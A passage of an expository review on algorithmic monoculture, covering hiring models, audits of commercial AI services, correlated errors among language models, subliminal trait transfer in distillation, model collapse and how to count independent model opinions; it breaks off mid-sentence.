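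Under monoculture, strong applicants are more likely to go without a job than under polyculture, and some weaker applicants are hired instead. But polyculture favours people who can apply to many firms, because each application is another chance at a lucky score. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App, a shared application service, in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

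The model assumes that all firms want the same people. Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more damage if firms want different strengths, because it would give less weight to an applicant's fit with a particular firm.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a vendor could combine all the firms' separate algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores. Every firm could then use the same product and still benefit from the variety among the original algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan show that such a combination can do at least as well as separate algorithms, but they doubt whether it is practical.

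### Being rejected everywhere by one rule

A shared algorithm can be objectionable on moral grounds as well as for inefficiency. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer is usually of no special moral concern. An employer who throws away every application in a green folder is foolish, but the applicant can go elsewhere. If every employer uses the same rule, the applicant loses access to a whole range of work for no good reason. Creel and Hellman think this is wrong even if the people rejected do not belong to any disadvantaged group, so their objection is distinct from one about discrimination.

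Hedden and Raghavan recount a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm was rejected for one job after another and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In later work, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would shut out fewer people. The alternative she prefers is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

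Hedden and Raghavan reply that rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all, even if the firms share a ranking, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. They add that a shared ranking isn't clearly more likely to shut out a whole social group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared ranking excludes a group of ten only if it puts all of them at the bottom. Independent rankings can exclude the group even if not all 90 are biased in this way, because a person can be second on every list and still get nothing if each firm has a different favourite. When nothing is known about the algorithms, the two systems are equally likely to exclude the group. A shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and independent algorithms are more likely to if none is.

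They also consider the view that fairness means giving everyone some chance of a job. They respond that candidates differ in merit, so fairness may require giving the jobs to the strongest.

This last reply is weaker than the others, because an arbitrary rule by definition doesn't pick the strongest. Peng and Garg's results also give Creel and Hellman some support. A shared algorithm may leave the same number of people without work, but more of them are rejected by mistake. Separate judges protect against this only if their mistakes are independent, and firms that buy from different suppliers may still get the same mistakes if the suppliers used the same data.

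*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that don't all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. If the failure comes from random choices made during training, retraining with different ones can produce a model that gets the person right. If the dataset contains nobody like that person, retraining on it won't help. Suppose that 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual background. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject everyone with that background. With 500 applicants the chance falls to 0.7%. In such cases more data is the only remedy, so buying from a second supplier with the same data doesn't help.

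### When rivalry rewards being different

In the hiring models, overlap harms a firm only when a rival has already hired the candidate it wanted. People who use AI to write, design or advertise may be harmed more directly, because they compete for the same audience. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that this kind of competition pushes users towards variety.

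In Raghavan's model, each user of an AI tool picks a type of content at random, with probabilities the user controls. Users of the same tool can make its answers more or less varied, but they can't change which answers are more likely than others. If several users produce the same type, each gets less. The simplest example has two users and two types of content, worth 3 and 2, and users who choose the same type share its value equally. If both always chose the better type, they would get 1.5 each, and either could get 2 by switching to the other type. At equilibrium, where neither gains by changing, each chooses the better type 80% of the time and gets 1.8 on average.

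More competitors or a heavier penalty for duplication makes the equilibrium more varied, but still less varied than would be best for everyone together. In the example, the two users serve an average of 3.6 of the 5 units of demand at equilibrium, and would serve 3.8 if each chose the better type only 60% of the time. A user who joins a rival on the popular type counts the share taken from the rival as a gain, although this meets no additional demand.

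Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players score only for answers nobody else gives. Six small language models played 25 rounds with tasks such as naming a fish that begins with S, and a seventh model checked the answers. As the number of players rose, the best settings were those that gave more varied answers, even though they produced more mistakes. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%, but against enough rivals Phi-3.5 did better because it had a wider range of correct answers. Rewording the prompt changed a model's preferred answers much less than switching to another model did.

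In a second test, with image generators producing app icons, users spread across more of the tools as competition increased, and the images became more varied. These are the author's own tests, and the game's rules penalise duplication. The tests show that language models can behave as the theory predicts, but they don't measure how heavily real markets penalise similar work.

The hiring model and the content model describe the same trade-off, in which users gain from accuracy and lose from overlap, although the two seem to reach opposite conclusions. Competition produces variety when duplicates are worth much less than originals and the available tools are close in quality, as may be true in advertising or fiction. It produces sameness when one tool is clearly more accurate, or when most of the harm from overlap falls on somebody else, such as the rival who hires second or the applicant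 every firm rejects. It also produces sameness when users benefit from matching one another, as with file formats, but Raghavan leaves such markets out of his model.

Programming is probably closer to the second case. A company that builds its billing software with Claude Code loses little if a competitor does the same, so competition gives companies little reason to choose different tools. That would fit the concentration among coding agents described in the previous section, although a product can also dominate because it is better.

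Competition between users also affects the companies that make the tools. In Raghavan's model, a tool that is worse on average can win customers by doing well where the leading tool is weak. Only a tool that ranks every possible answer correctly can keep the whole market against any rival. Developers therefore have reason to differentiate their models where customers want different things, but much less where every customer wants the same correct answer and loses nothing when a competitor has it too.

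## Audits of commercial systems and experiments on shared components

In the economic models, the harm from shared software depends on how often different systems make the same mistakes. Some researchers measure this by auditing commercial systems, usually without knowing how the companies built them. Others train their own models, vary what the models share, and check whether the models fail on the same cases.

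### Nine commercial services

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied nine services that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ rented to software developers between 2020 and 2022. Three judged whether a review was positive or negative, three recognised spoken commands, and three labelled the emotion on a face. An earlier audit had tested the services every year on the same eleven datasets, and Toups and colleagues used its records to find the cases that all three services for a task got wrong.

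One dataset holds 2,000 recordings of people saying a digit. Microsoft's speech recognition service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the services made their mistakes independently, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but all three failed on 12.9%. When Microsoft's service misheard a digit, the other two both misheard it 59% of the time, compared with the 12% that independence predicts. On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent services would.

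The services improved over those years, but mostly on cases that at least one rival already got right. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance of a service gaining at least half a percentage point of accuracy in a year. On average, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the cases that the service initially got wrong, but only about 10% of its gains came from those cases. On a set of 12,000 Chinese takeaway reviews, for example, Amazon's service got 303 more right in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 reviews that Baidu and Google both misread, but it began to misread 78 others that they both misread, so the number that all three misread did not fall.

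Some of this overlap probably comes from cases that are hard for any system, a rival explanation that the next section examines. Toups and colleagues estimated that, if the services were otherwise independent, about a quarter of the cases would need an error rate roughly 3.5 times the average to reproduce the results. They considered that extreme, and they also found joint failures on faces that all or most of ten human labellers had read the same way. But the same cases can also be hard for several services because their training data have the same gaps. The researchers couldn't test this because the companies disclosed very little about how they had built the services.

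People can make the same mistakes without sharing any software, so shared mistakes don't prove that AI systems share components. Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be benign or malignant. Both pairs agreed more often than would be expected if their answers were independent, on wrong answers as well as right ones. The dermatologists agreed more than the models, though two doctors are a very small sample. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, while the doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone.

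### One vendor and 156 employers

A newer audit comes closer to the case that worried Creel and Hellman, in which one rule shuts a person out of a whole field of work. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four years of records, ending in December 2022, from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played short online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already in the role, then used it to determine which applicants to recommend. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people.

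Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received no recommendation. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if decisions were independent, about one such person in 6,000 would receive none. This baseline is rough, because people who apply ten times may choose more selective employers. Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant's results through every model and found that each person would have received a recommendation from at least one. In their simulations, an applicant had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

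The hiring records provide more evidence about causes than the records of the nine services. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was rejected by the others using it. Other employers had different models but the same information about each applicant. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in many applications. The models also recommended everyone above a fixed score, so independent models would have left fewer people without any recommendation.

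But the audit counted rejections without testing whether they were mistakes. Some applicants may have been poor candidates for every job they chose. Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. The applicants in that study were fictitious and probably differed less in ability than real ones. With real applicants, more people might therefore have been rejected everywhere, even if every employer had judged them separately.

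Models from the same vendor did not all disadvantage the same group. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9. US guidelines call for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Although the pooled ratio was above 0.8, 10.6% of the individual jobs failed this test for Black applicants after a correction for the number of tests.

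### The gap for language models

These audits cover older kinds of software, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit that follows the same people through several deployed language models. Researchers have mostly used test questions instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree on the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is. A hospital that checks one company's model against another's may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

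Researchers can test computer code more strictly than most kinds of writing, because they can run many programs on the same inputs and see which ones fail. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures of programs written by language models overlapped more than independence predicts, particularly when the programs came from the same model or were in the same programming language. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39 on unusual inputs, where a backup program most needs to behave differently. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more correlated errors on its own datasets, so the effect of progress may depend on the task.

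### Experiments that vary the shared parts

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained models that shared known components to test whether shared parts cause shared failures. They measured outcome homogenization by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems were independent. A score of 1 means systemic failure is no more common than independence would produce, and the spoken-digit services described above would score nearly 5. The score can be very high for accurate systems even when few people are affected. In another spoken-digit dataset from that audit, the three services had error rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and all three failed on 0.2% of recordings. Independent services with those error rates would all fail on about one recording in 100,000, so the score is around 200.

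Bommasani and colleagues ran their experiments on shared data with loan records and American census records. From the census records, for example, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict income and a third to predict health insurance. They compared training all three models on the same people with training each model on a different, equally large random sample of the census records. They repeated the comparison with four types of model and many random samples.

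Models trained on data from the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on data from separate groups of people, although their average accuracy was almost identical. The effect was inconsistent in places and shrank as the datasets grew. It was also much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so a check that compares only average results by race could miss people whom every model gets wrong.

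The advantage of separate data fits the theory by Cohen and colleagues, in which models trained on one sample all inherit its gaps.

Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. For images, Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They compared three ways of building the pair:

- training both from scratch on the celebrity photographs;
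- starting both from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a large collection of images and captions, and adjusting all its weights;
- leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and training only a simple final layer for each task.

Bommasani and colleagues expected the models trained from scratch to be the least homogeneous, because they had no foundation model in common, but these models turned out to be the most homogeneous. The pair with CLIP's weights unchanged came next, and the pair with adjusted weights was the least homogeneous. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch, which shared all of their training data, picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had also learned from a much wider range of images.

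In a similar experiment with text, the researchers started every model from RoBERTa, an early language model. As before, outcomes were most homogeneous when the shared model's weights were left unchanged. Adjusting only 0.08% of the weights produced about the same homogeneity as adjusting all of them, so the proportion of weights that two models share is a poor guide to how alike their mistakes will be. The experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it can't show whether sharing RoBERTa made outcomes more homogeneous than sharing nothing.

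If these results carry over to current products, products built by heavily retraining a shared model, as Cursor and Cognition did with Kimi, will share fewer mistakes than products that only add instructions to it. But the experiments used tasks involving earrings and film reviews, which are far from what these products do. Bommasani and colleagues chose the components, so they could identify causes, but only for small models and artificial tasks. Toups and colleagues measured services in real use but had to guess at the causes. The two sets of results can't simply be combined. In the experiments, the effect of sharing exactly the same examples faded as the datasets grew, so it may explain little of the overlap between services trained on large collections. More data would not shrink the effect of a gap found in all the available sources.

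### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on traits that are not visible in the training data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student was never given the instruction about cats, but training could still make it more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

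The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Researchers have also found it in some smaller models from Alibaba and Google, but Nief and colleagues did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explained this by analyzing how training changes a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher.

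A simplified calculation shows why the preference can pass from teacher to student. If *d* is the small change in weights that gives the teacher its preference, and *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. When a student starts with the original model's weights, training it to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's preference or, at worst, not at all, even if the training text is only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so nothing guarantees any overlap.

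*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation for cases where an instruction gives the teacher its preference. The instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal signals, and the student learns a similar vector. In tests with ten traits, a model's vectors fitted its own number sequences more reliably than another model's. Preferences that the vector could not induce directly, such as a liking for raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to the student.

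Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. The transfer occurred when they trained the students with LoRA, which adds a small trainable adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a Qwen student chose a wolf 50.4% of the time when the opening instruction matched the one from its training, but only 12.9% of the time without that instruction. Its rate before training was 8.9%.

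Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with Nief and colleagues about LoRA, and with Cloud and colleagues about the need for shared starting weights. They produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small research model, while training all its weights. They also produced it between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs, although it was usually much weaker. For each combination, the table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than any student in a comparison group, whose teachers had no such preference. It also gives the median increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

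| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, trained on the data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
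| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student is trained only on numbers. Some of the signal is in how often the teacher produces each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws from the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference, and OLMo students 5–36%. Many of the stronger Pythia results came from long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

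The results were different when students learned from the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next word. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sometimes passed more strongly from a different parent model than from the student's own. But those probabilities can include the names of the animals even when the text does not. In one variant, with a larger Pythia model as the student, almost nothing passed once the researchers removed the names. A company that distils its own models can use full probabilities, while a rival that collects answers through a website usually gets only text.

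These experiments suggest that shared ancestry matters most when a developer trains a model on output from a close relative. If Cursor trained its model on the output of another product built on the same Kimi base, the model could pick up preferences that no filter on the text would catch. If Moonshot trained its base model on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, this hidden transfer would probably be weak, though the content of the answers could still teach the model Claude's habits. Tang and colleagues also mention two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after researchers had filtered it.

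The experiments are good evidence that models can become alike through a shared cause alone, because no task requires a model to prefer owls or wolves. But they mostly test favourite animals in small models, so they don't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared causes of this kind. Researchers may eventually be able to look for inherited traits directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the effect beyond text, identifies the traits a student has acquired from the changes in its weights, without access to the teacher's data.

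### Training on model output again and again

If models learn from the output of earlier models, each generation might be less varied than the last. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the result, known as model collapse, as a gradual loss of information about the real data. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, a model eventually always produces the same token.

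Sampling alone can reduce variety when models learn from one another's output, even if no model prefers common answers. Suppose a model uses ten words equally often, and each new model learns how often to use them from 100 words written by the last. Two random words from the first model differ 90% of the time. On average, each generation loses 1% of the remaining variety, because a finite sample rarely reproduces the frequencies exactly and a word that drops out cannot return. After 100 generations, two random words differ about 33% of the time, and eventually only one word is left. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift. Separate chains of models would usually end up with different words, so drift reduces variety within a chain without making the chains alike. It makes all the models in an industry alike only if they learn from one another or from the same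 pool of text.

Real models can lose variety faster than this because developers often set them to favour likely answers, and post-training narrows their writing further, as a later section describes. But the loss depends heavily on the data. If about a tenth of each sample in the example comes from the original text, variety levels off at about 85%. If the samples contain no original text but double in size each generation, it levels off at about 88%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses the second remedy by treating repeated training as a random walk of the model's weights, to study how much data each generation needs to prevent collapse.

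The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if each generation trains on the original data and all the model-written text so far. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers have found that errors level off under such schemes, while others argue that keeping the old data only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of model-written data can cause collapse, but also cites a proof that training remains stable if the share of real data is high enough.

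Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tests whether a model's errors grow without limit, and lists other meanings of the term, including a narrowing of the output to one or a few types. A model whose errors stay limited can still be worse than one trained only on real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports for models trained on all the accumulated data. It could also lose rare words and ideas with little effect on its average error, because they seldom appear in the test text. This loss matters more than the average error for judging whether AI systems are becoming alike.

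Most of these studies follow a single chain of models, but the internet contains text from many models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The models in a group began as identical copies, and each trained on its own share of a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. They then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round. There were ten rounds, and after each one the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

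A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but its performance deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average performance over all ten rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. In groups of one or two, larger models deteriorated more. Variety among the models still helped when a tenth of the data in each round was real. Hodel and West attribute the benefit to models correcting one another's errors. The experiment varied the number of models and measured accuracy, so it is better evidence that sameness harms performance over time than that models trained on a common pool become alike.

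It also suggests why developers might not prevent the damage. Combining all the data in one model helps immediately, while the benefits of keeping several models appear only after repeated rounds of training, and competitors would get some of them. Because the leading companies disclose little about their training data, outsiders can't tell how much model-written text they use or how much new human writing they add. The companies test their models before release and would probably notice a fall in accuracy, but they would be less likely to notice the gradual disappearance of unusual phrases or unpopular ideas, which few tests measure.

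## Comparisons of mistakes on test questions

Hard cases may explain much of the overlap that Toups and colleagues found between commercial services, but three services per task are too few to tell. There is far more evidence on language models. The organisations behind public leaderboards test hundreds of models on the same multiple-choice questions and publish the answers, so researchers can compare mistakes question by question.

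### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and three colleagues, uses two of these leaderboards. The one on Hugging Face covers openly published models, while Stanford University's HELM also covers models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

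| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answer options per question | usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected rate if models picked a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
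| Extra agreement if both are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by picking answers at random. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to agreement when the others are held constant. For accuracy, the table compares a pair of average models with a pair that are each one standard deviation above average, which usually means more accurate than about five in six models. On HELM, that difference in accuracy adds six times as much agreement as having the same maker.

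The effect of architecture is hard to interpret because two fine-tuned models with the same architecture often started from the same weights. The regression also leaves out training data, so an effect of shared data could appear as an effect of architecture or accuracy.

Matching wrong answers can also suggest an undisclosed connection between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,100 HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Separately built models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so one probably derives from the other.

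### A measure that allows for accuracy

Counting only shared wrong answers discards most of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that uses all of them, along with the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The measure then subtracts the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

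expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*K* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and *K* is the number of options. The first term covers cases where both models are right. The second covers cases where both choose the same one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The similarity score is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, the score is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25.

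Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of test questions, and in all 14 subjects of the larger set. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, but both teams drew on the same leaderboard.

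Goel and colleagues found that the trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. The similarity score between Falcon3, a small transformer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. The researchers suggest that developers use similar sets of instructions for this training, which would make their models' mistakes more alike.

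They also tested a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, the state-space design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. But in their figures, the Mamba version was less than half as similar to Llama as the Falcon transformer was, both before and after instruction training, and the same held for a model from the French company Mistral. This suggests that the design makes some difference, though the comparison covers only one small family of models.

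Shared mistakes weaken a common way of testing AI, in which one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In their data, graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias across nine graders. One grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Among models of equal accuracy, graders still favoured those whose mistakes were similar to their own.

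Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger model usually improved more when the two had started out making different mistakes. Developers who want better graders and teachers therefore have a reason to keep dissimilar models.

### A simulated job market

For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 job adverts, on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated 450 of these pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. Part of the correlation comes from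 the method, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, that mistake became part of every model's error.

The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms advertising the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had instead picked applicants independently and at random, an applicant would have had a 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% chance of getting no interviews. With the language models, about 20% of applicants got none. The share was somewhat higher when the firms all used models from the same company, or all used recent models, but these increases were small compared with the effect of all the firms using a single model.

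This simulation doesn't measure how many people the models treated unfairly. Twenty perfect judges of the same applicants for the same job would all interview the same 25% and reject the rest, so accurate models would also shut some applicants out of every interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants may have been poor candidates. The résumés came from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance, so many would have been a bad match for any particular advert. The simulation is better evidence that firms buying from different suppliers gain only part of the independence they might expect.

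In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. The results broadly matched the theory of Peng and Garg, who also worked on this study. When all firms used the same language model, they were less likely to hire the best applicants than in any other market that used language models, but applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

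Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models shared more errors than randomly selected models, but each was more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model has the same trade-off, but it uses assumed error rates instead of real language models.

### How many opinions a group of models is worth

Companies often run several AI agents on a problem and treat agreement as confirmation. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that these agents may be wrong in the same way. It cites the 60% figure from HELM as evidence, but an agreement rate doesn't directly show how much a second or third model adds.

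Statisticians have a formula for that. Suppose *n* estimates have errors of equal variance (the average squared distance from their mean), and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the variance of a single error multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent estimates, it is the variance of a single error divided by *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

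*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, ten estimates are worth ten. If *r* is 1, they are worth one.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 closed yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions that Spiro flagged as probably affected.

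Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. But the 0.77 correlation partly reflects the unpredictability of the events themselves. Suppose two people forecast events that are true coin flips, and each says 50%, plus or minus a random slip of about 10 points. Both forecasts will be about 50 points too low when the answer is yes and about 50 points too high when it is no, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 even though their slips are independent.

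The figure of 1.2 therefore shows how little averaging the three models helps, but not how much of the problem comes from the models themselves. To compare the models fairly with people, researchers would need individual human forecasts on the same questions. A shared lean towards one side is better evidence of a common bias, and Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 points on average. Their bias also varied by topic much as human forecasters' bias did before ChatGPT existed. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned it from human writing, though the comparison covers only five topics.

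*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million answers from 15 openly published models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. It measures each error in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 such answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. A team of 30 copies of one model typically had an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single copy.

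They then split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varies from one answer to the next. Within a team, the remainders were unrelated, as they would be for independent answers. Almost all of the correlation between errors came from questions on which the model was consistently too high or too low. Averaging more answers cannot remove an error they all share, and debate didn't remove it either. After three rounds in which the agents saw one another's answers, their disagreement had fallen by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

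Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike in this than models from different families. Fortuna and Bertalanič list several possible causes, including similar training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. They flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key and found that removing them made little difference.

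All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This could be a shared solution to uncertainty, because any system that is unsure of a number does well to move its guess towards a typical size. People show a similar pattern when they judge magnitudes. But this tendency explained only about a sixth of the models' shared error.

### Hard questions and the choice of null model

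In the estimation study, answers could be independent on each question and still be strongly correlated across the whole test. The same can happen with right and wrong answers, as it did with the screening programs that all did worse on unusual CVs. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two unconnected models each answer the easy ones with 90% accuracy and the hard ones with 50%.

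| | Both right | Both wrong | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 82% |
| Hard questions | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 50% |
| Whole test | 53% | 13% | 66% |
| Prediction from overall accuracy of 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 58% |

An analyst who knew only the overall accuracy would mistake the extra 8 points for a connection. They would calculate a similarity score of 0.08/0.42 = 0.19, which is higher than any score in Goel and colleagues' comparison of Falcon, Llama and Mistral.

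Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the leaderboard data. Nikhil Garg worked on both their paper and Kim's, so the criticism comes partly from one of the original researchers. They used item response theory, a method from the design of exams, which gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

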